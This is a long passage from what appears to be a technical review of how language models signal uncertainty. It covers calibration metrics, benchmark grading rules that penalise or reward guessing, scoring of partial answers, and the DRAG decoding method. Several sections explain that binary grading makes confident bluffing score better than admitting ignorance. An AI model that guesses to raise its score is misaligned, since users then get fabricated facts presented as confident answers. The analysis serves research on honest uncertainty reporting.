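Recalibration doesn't repair poor discrimination. Terven and colleagues fitted a formula on 500 separate questions to convert the P(True) scores Qwen3-14B gave its own answers into more realistic probabilities. On TriviaQA, this cut the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed at 0.779 because the formula changed the scores but not their order.

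Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. The researchers conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their true statements from their false ones. If so, a developer who wants fewer errors must also give up some correct answers.

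### What it costs to remove errors

Yona and colleagues estimated that loss with a simulation rather than measuring it on a real model. They generated 25,000 imaginary answers, 75% of them right, and drew a confidence score for each from one of two overlapping distributions, so that right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones. They chose the distributions to reproduce a reliability diagram that Nakkiran and colleagues had published in 2025, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71.

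They then withheld every answer below a threshold and gradually raised it. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. On 100 questions, the model would start with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. At the 5% target, it would give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and decline the other 59. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers are lost. This loss drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95 or more. According to Yona and colleagues, no published method comes near that level on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

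The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of the 41 answers it gives, 5 are wrong, or about 12%. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the loss would be much greater, and the two published distributions imply that the model would keep only about 3% of its correct answers. This figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers receive very high scores, which the simulation assumes.

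The simulation also treats each answer as either right or wrong. A model with partial knowledge could turn some of the 59 withheld answers into true statements by giving only the year or the country. Yona and colleagues themselves favour giving uncertain answers with a hedge.

Their recommended way to report results is an error-utility curve. For each threshold t, the tester calculates two shares:

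Utility(t) = (right answers with confidence of at least t) / (all questions)

Error(t) = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t) / (all questions)

Plotting utility against error rate shows how many correct answers remain at each error rate. The curve for the worked example has only three points. Answering everything gives a utility of 65% and an error rate of 35%, answering only at 90% confidence gives 35% and 15%, and answering nothing gives zero for both. Moving from the first policy to the second removes 20 errors and 30 correct answers per 100 questions.

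A single AUROC can't replace the curve. Two hypothetical models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly and have an AUROC of 0.80. Model A gives its lowest confidence to 15 of its 25 errors and ranks its other answers at random. Model B gives its highest confidence to 45 of its 75 correct answers and ranks the rest at random. To get down to 5 errors, model A has to withhold about half of its correct answers and model B about a third. To eliminate every error, model A would have to withhold almost all its answers, while model B could keep the 45 correct answers it ranked highest.

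A developer can reduce a model's errors by making it decline more often, but this only moves the model to another point on the same curve. Yona and colleagues ask researchers to show that a new method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate. They also want tests for side effects, because a model trained to decline obscure questions may become evasive about well-known facts.

As evidence, they plot real models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors, while those with fewer errors gave up many correct answers. None combined high utility with a low error rate. This pattern fits their argument, but the plot shows each model at only one threshold for answering, chosen by its developer. It doesn't show how well the model's confidence would have separated right answers from wrong ones at other thresholds.

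### Could better probes separate true from false?

Opponents of this view reply that models may already contain the information, since training rewards them for predicting text and keeping track of what is true should help with that. They see current methods of reading a model's internal states as the bottleneck, and think better probes may yet separate true answers from false ones. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found is evidence for their position.

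Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that it will succeed for rarely mentioned facts. It would require an internal representation of truth that works across all such facts, and existing probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question. They also cite work in which models trained to confess learned to report deliberate rule-breaking, but the training did not carry over to factual errors. They take this as a sign that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

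Newer experiments show that training can improve discrimination. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, against 0.779 for the original model's judgement. On NQ-Open, a set of search queries not used in its training, its AUROC was 0.787, against 0.648 for the original. Wu and colleagues used only mathematics problems to train a small Qwen model to state its confidence, and its AUROC on short factual questions rose from 0.561 to 0.704.

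The gap is therefore not fixed, though on facts these gains stop near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues describe. Scores can be higher in mathematics, where the model trained by Wu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition. One likely reason is that a model can check a calculation for contradictions but can't do the same for a half-remembered birthday. If that is right, results from mathematics are weak evidence of how well probes can perform on isolated facts.

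### Figures for recent models

Wu and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The last column of the table below, calculated from each model's accuracy, gives the Brier score the model would get if it stated that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
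|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29.9% | 0.318 | 0.748 | 0.284 | 0.210 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 | 0.248 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but had the least useful confidence. Its calibration error was almost equal to its share of wrong answers, as it would be if its stated confidence had been near 100% every time. Only GPT-5 beat the constant. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because setting it requires knowing a model's accuracy on new questions in advance. Claude with reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but did no better than the constant because its percentages were too high.

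*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private multiple-choice test, found that calibration generally improves with model size and longer reasoning, but some newer models do worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, well above the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50% confidence. Two models beat the human tester. Multiple choice is an easier setting than open questions because the right answer is among the options.

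Models also state high confidence in wrong answers when they work with outside evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. In one test condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, so withholding every answer below 80% would have removed only 28% of the errors.

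The longest public record of calibration comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Many of the questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the results are only a rough guide to calibration on short factual questions. Models give a percentage confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports the RMS calibration error in percentage points. In August 2025 the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 25.3% right, with a calibration error of 50. For February 2026, the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces leaderboard figures of 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 34.4% accuracy and an error of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6. By autumn 2026 the top entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, and the next had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20.

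Part of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 when it gets 10% of the questions right and 40 when it gets 50% right, although its stated confidence hasn't changed. The entry with an error of 20 is more impressive. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the RMS error, so that model's average confidence was at most about 67%. The same limit for the top entry is about 94%.

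The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence will get about 300 wrong. A test made from only those 300 questions would show 70% confidence and no correct answers. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

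Some of the official answers are wrong as well. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the revised test, eight leading models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and its stated confidence stays the same, a gain of that size would reduce its calibration error by roughly the same amount.

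## How grading rules treat partial answers and abstentions

A model with partial knowledge can guess the full detail, give a coarser answer or abstain. The grading rule determines which of these scores best. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai and colleagues call this binary grading and prove that abstaining is never the best policy under it, whatever the model believes about the answer. An abstention always scores 0, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is above 0 unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

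A model might be sure that Mark Bils was born in 1958 but have no idea of the day. If the grader compares full dates, "1958" and "I don't know" both earn nothing, while guessing "22 March 1958" earns 1/365 of a point on average, or about 0.003. The guess therefore has the highest expected score, even though it is almost certainly false.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, an admission of ignorance could still rate below a "fair" response that contains invented facts. Several of the nine also use a language model to compare answers, and it sometimes accepts a wrong bluff as right.

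Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will be enough. Suppose one model always signals its uncertainty correctly, and a second model is the same except that it guesses when unsure. The second model scores higher on every binary test, so developers who compete on those tests have a reason to prefer it. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

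### The confidence needed to answer

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is positive when p(1 + k) > k, so a model should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

A 1-point penalty for wrong answers gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a 3-point penalty gives 75% and a 9-point penalty gives 90%. With no penalty, as in binary grading, the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues start from a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%. Credit for abstaining also sets a threshold. If "I don't know" earns half a point and wrong answers lose nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

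Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established AI tests to do the same, and to state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers lets it choose the better policy for that penalty. Suppose a calibrated model has 95% confidence in 50 of its answers and 60% confidence in another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 77.5 right and 22.5 wrong on average. If it gives only the 95% answers, it gets 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong. With a penalty of 1, answering everything scores 55 and giving only the 95% answers scores 45. With a penalty of 9, the scores are −125 and 25. If the penalty is hidden, the grading favours whichever model happens to use the policy that suits it.

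Testers could also ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare the model's accuracy and error rates. Kalai and colleagues use "behavioural calibration" to mean that a model gives the most useful response in which its confidence is at least the threshold t. At a 75% threshold, such a model would answer "1958" if it were 30% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year. However, the proposed scoring has only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"), so the year would earn a point only if the grader counted it as fully right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are incomplete and that leaving out details is another way to signal doubt. They defend the scheme as a practical improvement on grading answers only as right or wrong.

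### Four grades in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has a grade for partial answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools. They are instructed to give just the answer and to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions don't specify how sure a model has to be before it answers.

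A second language model grades the replies. The paper illustrates the four grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The last column below shows what each grade adds to the tested model's total score.

| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | +1 |
| "25" | Partially correct | 0 |
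| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect | −1 |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted | 0 |

The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

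Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 10 partially right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its index is 40 − 30 = 10, and its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. Both figures would be the same if it had abstained on the 10 questions it got partially right. A reply of "25" therefore scores the same as no reply, although it is within 1% of the true value.

Under the index, an unsure model does better to abstain than to give a partial answer. A partial answer scores 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so one with a 95% chance of being right scores −0.05 on average, while an abstention always scores 0. The best policy is therefore to give the fully detailed answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right and to abstain otherwise.

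A partial answer may be graded incorrect and score −1 instead of 0. The grader's instructions reserve the partial grade for answers that are "accurate and nearly complete", but the examples in them apply it inconsistently. If the reference is software version 1.5.0, the reply "1.5" is graded incorrect because it is correct but incomplete. A profit of "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives too much detail, yet "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. One sample reply is an admission of ignorance followed by the suggestion that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. It counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. Given these examples, a grader could reasonably score "1958" as either 0 or −1 when the question asks for a full date.

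There is a case for strict grading, since each question specifies the form of the answer and "25" doesn't meet a request for one decimal place. The designers also chose fields in which people need exact figures. But a test with these rules can't measure whether a model uses partial knowledge well.

### How to read a hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, though it is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. In the worked case, 30 of the model's 80 answers were wrong, or 37.5%, but its hallucination rate was 50% because it failed to get 60 questions right. Two models with the same rate can therefore make very different numbers of errors. At a rate of 50%, a model with 90% accuracy makes 5 errors per 100 questions, and a model with 20% accuracy makes 40.

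The rate also goes up slightly when a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer. If the model in the example had answered one more question correctly, its rate would be 30/59, or 51%. A model that never answers has a rate of zero.

A model that never answers would also have an index of 0. In the original test, that would have put it fourth out of 37, because only three of the 36 real models scored above zero. The real model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty in a future version, so that a model with 50 right and 50 wrong answers would score 25 instead of 0. The threshold for answering would then fall from 50% to 33%.

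Artificial Analysis uses a different combination for its main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%, according to its methods description, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The model in the worked case would earn 10 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.50 = 6.5 of the 15 points available.

If that model guessed on its 20 abstentions and got 10 right, its Omniscience Index would stay at 10, but its hallucination rate would rise to 80% and its contribution to the leaderboard would fall to 6.0. To keep that contribution from falling, it would have to get about 14 of the 20 guesses right. The threshold for guessing is therefore higher under the combined score than under the Omniscience Index, near 70% in this case. The combined score also gives 5 points to a model that abstains every time, the same as a model that answers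 every question and gets half right.

A prominent general leaderboard now takes some account of wrong guesses, which is a version of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The change had a visible effect in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the Google model's gains on the leaderboard partly to fewer hallucinations. Wrong guesses still carry little weight, and partial answers still count as abstentions.

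Artificial Analysis (2026) rewards calibrated confidence more directly in its Decision Index v2, a leaderboard for models that make decisions. It scores each question from 0 to 100, with right answers above 50 and wrong ones below, and the model's confidence in its top answer moves the score within that half. Two of the index's tests include an option to say "I don't know" or decline, in ten alternative wordings so that a model can't rely on recognising one phrase. Both tests are multiple-choice, so a model can't offer a less detailed answer of its own.

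### How close a number has to be

The AA-Omniscience grader accepts a number only if it is correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. SimpleQA originally had the same rule, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of that test, specifies an acceptable range for each numerical answer. For a question about the length of the Cape Argus Cycle Tour, the reference answer is 105 km and the grader accepts anything from 103 to 107 km, whereas the original rule would have rejected 103 km.

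That range allows an error of about 2%. The reply "25" for coal coke is off by less than 1%, so a test with a similar tolerance for that question would have given it full credit. SimpleQA Verified sets the range separately for each question because an error of two matters little for the length of a cycle race but a lot for the number of someone's children.

A tolerance makes grading fairer to near misses, but the grading is still binary. An answer of 103 km, which is within the range, gets the same mark as 105 km, while 102 km, which is outside it, gets the same mark as 500 km. A model also gains nothing by saying its figure is approximate, since "105 km" and "about 105 km" would get the same mark.

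Grading rules also need to distinguish carefully between a wrong answer and no answer. SimpleQA Verified clarifies its rules on hedged replies and gives the grader more examples of how models decline to answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual knowledge, reports that a grader using an earlier prompt gave the label "not attempted" to irrelevant answers, garbled text and unjustified refusals, all of which should have counted as incorrect. On one model's output, the grader agreed with human experts on this distinction 75% of the time. Adding examples of the three failures to the prompt raised agreement to 98%.

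Such mistakes don't affect accuracy, since neither label earns credit, but they do affect any score that penalizes wrong answers. In the worked case, moving 5 of the 30 wrong answers into "not attempted" would raise the Omniscience Index from 10 to 15 and lower the hallucination rate from 50% to 42%.

### Credit for a correct but less detailed answer

GRANOLA, the grading method that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the single reference answer with a list that runs from most to least detailed. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School, the list could be the Barbican Centre, London and the United Kingdom. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any entry. A second score, informativeness, depends on the position i of the most detailed entry that it matches:

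Informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

The number λ sets how quickly the credit shrinks. With λ = 0.5, the Barbican Centre earns 1, London earns 0.61 and the United Kingdom earns 0.37. A reply that matches nothing earns 0.

The discount depends on how many entries come before the answer in the list, which is only loosely related to how informative the answer is. Yona and colleagues had a language model write the lists. For the question of where Marcel Gaumont died, the model put the region Île-de-France between Paris and France. With λ = 0.5, that extra entry lowers the credit for "France" from 0.61 to 0.37, although the answer is just as useful. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the generated answers were true, but about 6% of the cases included an uninformative one, such as "a music label" for the question of which label represents Sarah Buxton.

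Matching dates is also difficult because GRANOLA compares words. Its F1 score combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. "22 March 1958" and "1958" have an F1 score of 0.5. If the cut-off for a match were below 0.5, a date with the wrong day and month would get credit for the year.

GRANOLA scores both errors and abstentions as 0, so a model can raise its score by being less specific but never by abstaining. Counting answers as correct at any level of detail also rewards very vague answers. Ellinger and Groh show this with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small model that got only 14% of birth and death dates right. Reducing every date it gave to the century raised its accuracy to 87% without adding any information.

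Ellinger and Groh propose a score that measures how far an answer narrows the possibilities:

G = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range)

For dates, the range starts at 1,000 years and can narrow to one day, a factor of about 365,000. A correct year narrows the range by a factor of 1,000, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A correct decade narrows it by a factor of 100 and scores log(100) / log(365,000), or 0.36. Each tenfold narrowing adds 0.18. A wrong answer at any level scores −1 and an abstention scores 0.

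Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if pG − (1 − p) > 0, where p is the probability that the answer earns G. This simplifies to p > 1/(1 + G), the threshold in the last column of the table.

| Level of detail | Credit if right | Confidence needed to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |

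A coarser answer requires more confidence because it earns fewer points than a precise one when right but loses the same number when wrong. For places, Ellinger and Groh score an answer by how many of the 1,092 cities in their data it leaves possible. Naming a country typically leaves 32, so the correct country scores 0.51.

Suppose a model's best guess at a date has a 30% chance of getting the day right and a 95% chance of getting the year right. On the log scale, answering with the day has an expected score of 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 = −0.40, while answering with only the year has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = +0.46. The next table compares these scores with those under the other rules. It assumes that AA-Omniscience's grader would mark a correct year as partially correct, and that the GRANOLA list has entries for day, month and year.

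| Grading rule | Day | Year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, full date required | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience index, per question | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0 |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Log-scale utility | −0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |

With the same knowledge, the model should guess the day under binary grading, abstain under AA-Omniscience and give the year under the other two rules. The GRANOLA result is sensitive to λ, and the day scores better if λ is above about 0.58.

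The log scale is also partly arbitrary. A starting range of 1,000 years makes sense for historical figures, but anyone asking about a living economist already knows the century. If the starting range were 100 years, the credit for a correct year would drop from 0.54 to 0.44, and "the twentieth century" would earn nothing. A date that is one day off gets the same penalty as one that is three centuries off. A reply more detailed than the reference counts as wrong, even if it is true, because the grader can't verify the extra detail. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty doesn't account for how much the value of information varies with the situation.

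The size of the penalty can also affect which model scores higher. When Ellinger and Groh trained Qwen3.5-9B to adapt its level of detail, its average score on dates rose from 0.20 to 0.38. With no penalty for errors, the score for the same answers would have fallen slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

Of these rules, the log scale comes closest to rewarding good use of partial knowledge, because it credits coarser answers and penalizes wrong ones. However, it needs a natural way to count the remaining possibilities, and most facts other than dates and places don't have one. GRANOLA covers more kinds of question, and a penalty for wrong answers would be easy to add.

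### Accuracy and hallucination rates in late 2026

When Jackson and colleagues published AA-Omniscience in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, even though the instructions told them that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly.

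By October 2026 the best index had risen to 48, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the test. For this 3,000-question version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised those with errors or ambiguities. Models score on average only 2 points lower than on the first version, so most of the rise since 2025 reflects better models.

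Hallucination rates still vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Gemini models at high effort.

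A low rate is less impressive if the model achieved it by withholding answers that it had right. To check this, we need each model's accuracy, which follows from its index and hallucination rate. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions, and so

Index / 100 = A − H(1 − A)

A = (Index / 100 + H) / (1 + H)

For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50, or about 65%. The other models' rankings put bounds on their accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon's index was no higher than Claude Opus 5.5's 48, so its accuracy was at most about 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on the test. If that ranking also used the index, Carbon's accuracy was at least 53%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5.

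| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at least 65% | at most 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | at least 53% | at most 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 50% | 2 to 4 |

Per 100 questions, Argon gave at least 15 fewer right answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and about 13 to 15 fewer wrong ones. If Argon's accuracy was at its upper limit of 50%, only about half of Claude's additional answers were right. Argon would be the better choice for users who consider a wrong answer worse than a missing one, and Claude would be better for users who can easily check answers.

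Argon may have known less, so we can't conclude that it withheld 15 answers it knew. The instructions set no confidence threshold, so they may also have made it more cautious than was best for its index score. A model that took them to mean "answer only if almost certain" would withhold answers with a 70% chance of being right, each of which would have added 0.4 points to the total on average.

The evidence is more favourable for Carbon. It had at most about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions and at least 53 right ones, so it lost at most 12 correct answers per 100 relative to Claude Opus 5.5 by keeping its rate low, and possibly none. Its rate was higher than Argon's, but it also got at least 3 more questions right per 100. Those extra correct answers could come from answering more readily or, since Carbon is the stronger model overall, from knowing more.

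The spread from 4% to 59% somewhat supports the incentive argument. All these models saw the same instructions, and they differed much more in how often they guessed than in accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Both findings suggest that training choices strongly influence guessing, though some models may also be better at recognising what they don't know.

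Each model appears here at only one threshold for answering, so these figures can't settle what caution costs any one of them.

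## Answering a short question with less detail

A model that is sure of the year but not the day needs a rule for choosing which to give. People make this choice whenever they answer from memory, and psychologists worked out much of how they do it before anyone applied the idea to language models. In both cases, the rule is roughly to give the most detailed answer that seems likely enough to be right.

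### How people choose the level of detail

A witness may not remember that an accident happened at 5:17 but may be confident that it was between 5:00 and 5:30. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, tested how people choose the precision, or "grain size", of such answers. They gave 40 students at the University of Haifa 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The students first answered each question at two levels of precision that the researchers had set. For example, they gave a 3-year range and a 10-year range for the year Boris Becker last won the Wimbledon final. Then they imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to submit.

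The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. Students submitted the wide answer to 59% of the questions, and 59% of all their submitted answers were right. Choosing at random in the same proportions would have given about 57%, so their choices hardly raised overall accuracy. But they were better than chance at choosing when to give the narrow answer. Half of the narrow answers they submitted were right, compared with 21% of those they held back.

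Goldsmith and colleagues considered two rules that people might follow. In the simpler one, a person gives the narrow answer if confidence in it passes a threshold and otherwise falls back on the wide one. In the other, a person weighs the chance that each answer is right against what it is worth. To compare the rules, the researchers paid students 1 shekel for a right wide answer and either 2 or 5 shekels for a right narrow one, and deducted 1 shekel for any wrong answer. If the narrow answer is right with probability n and the wide one with probability w, the expected payments at the lower rate are

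Narrow: 2n − (1 − n) = 3n − 1

Wide: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The narrow answer therefore pays better when n is more than two thirds of w. At 5 shekels, it pays better when n is more than one third of w. Students gave more narrow answers when these paid more, but they don't seem to have compared the two probabilities. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) reports that a simple threshold on the narrow answer accounted for about 90% of the choices, while the rule that weighs both answers accounted for 76%.

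How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the confidence is. In a second experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, students were on average 45% confident in their narrow answers, but only 28% of those answers were right. They were 71% confident in their wide answers, and 65% of those were right. The students were more overconfident in their narrow answers, and this kind of overconfidence makes people too ready to give them.

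People also remember approximate facts for longer than exact ones. In *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) had 72 students read an invented police interview full of heights, times and sums of money, then tested them immediately, a day later or a week later. Accuracy fell more slowly when students could choose between an exact figure and a range than when they had to be exact. With that choice, accuracy held steady between the one-day and one-week tests. In the model behind these experiments, a person gives the exact answer if it passes the threshold, a coarser answer if only that passes, and no answer if neither does.

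If people followed only a confidence threshold, someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would have to give a strangely wide range, such as "between 1880 and 1970", to be reasonably sure of being right. Ackerman and Goldsmith let 24 students choose any range they liked for 20 hard questions and 20 moderately hard ones. The students could have made every range wide enough to be safe, but only 37% of their answers to the hard questions were right, compared with 63% for the moderate ones. They also reported lower confidence on the hard questions, so they were knowingly giving ranges that were too narrow. Another group, who could also reply "don't know", did so for 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones.

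Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people apply a second threshold, for how informative an answer must be. If no answer passes both thresholds, people would rather admit ignorance than give an absurdly vague answer. A language model needs a similar second threshold.

### How GRANOLA-EQ was built

To test whether a model chooses its level of detail well, researchers need questions with several correct answers ranked by detail. Yona and colleagues made GRANOLA-EQ by adding coarser answers to EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata facts with templates such as "Who founded [X]?". They kept 16 of its 24 relations (kinds of fact, such as birthplace or author) and dropped those whose answers were already coarse, such as the continent a country belongs to. GRANOLA-EQ has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each, listed from finest to coarsest.

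For each question, a program looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the thing asked about and of the answer. Google's model PaLM 2-L then used these descriptions to write the list of answers. It was instructed to stop before any answer that a person could give from the wording of the question alone. For the author of the play *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

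About 30% of names matched several Wikidata entries. "Berlin", for example, is also a town in Massachusetts and another in Maryland. The program took the entry with the lowest number, which worked for Berlin, but for a question about who wrote the novel *Enduring Love*, it picked the 2004 film. Yona and colleagues had a language model check whether each description suited its question, and removed 1,409 questions on that basis. Their manual check found no false answers, but it found answers in the wrong order in 9% of cases, as when "a public university" came before "a public university in Utah". GRANOLA-EQ is therefore more reliable for judging whether an answer is true than for judging how detailed it is.

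Existing similarity measures can't replace such lists. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning, on PaLM 2-L's answers. Fully correct answers scored 0.83 on average. Answers that were right only at a coarser level scored 0.28, almost the same as the 0.26 for wrong answers.

### DRAG: sample, compare, answer

DRAG, short for "Decoding with Response Aggregation", changes how a developer uses a model but not the model itself. It works as follows:

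1. The model answers the same question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. A language model receives all the answers and looks for the most specific statement that is consistent with every one of them.
3. The system gives that statement as its reply, or "I don't know" if the answers have nothing meaningful in common.

The instructions for the second step include an example in which the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. A majority vote would choose Hamburg, but DRAG should reply "Germany".

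DRAG's answer has to fit every sample, so one stray sample can make it much less detailed. If nine of ten sampled dates fall in the 1950s and the tenth is in 1961, DRAG can't answer "the 1950s", and the next natural level is the twentieth century. A rule that needs only eight of the ten to agree would keep the decade. Stray samples become more common with more samples or a higher temperature, so a developer can adjust both settings to trade detail for accuracy.

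Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on PaLM 2-L and the smaller PaLM 2-M. Their headline result is that DRAG's accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points when any answer on the list counted as right, instead of only the finest one. The same change in grading added about 5 points for the models' ordinary answers. The 20-point gain therefore measures how often DRAG was right only at a coarser level, not how much more accurate it was than ordinary answers.

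DRAG also compares well with ordinary answers, though the difference is smaller. PaLM 2-M's ordinary answers were wrong at every level of detail for 50% of the questions, and DRAG reduced this to about 36%. With DRAG, the model abstained on 7% of the questions and gave a correct coarse answer to 20%, up from about 5%. These figures imply that correct answers with full detail fell from about 45% to 37%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure cut errors by a similar amount, but the model then abstained on about 20% of the questions and gave no more coarse answers than before.

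Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. DRAG's accuracy dropped steeply as subjects became less popular when only the most specific answer counted as correct, but the drop levelled off when less specific answers also counted. The accuracy of the models' ordinary answers did not level off, even with the same lenient grading. Yona and colleagues infer that the models have some knowledge of very rare subjects, but in less detail.

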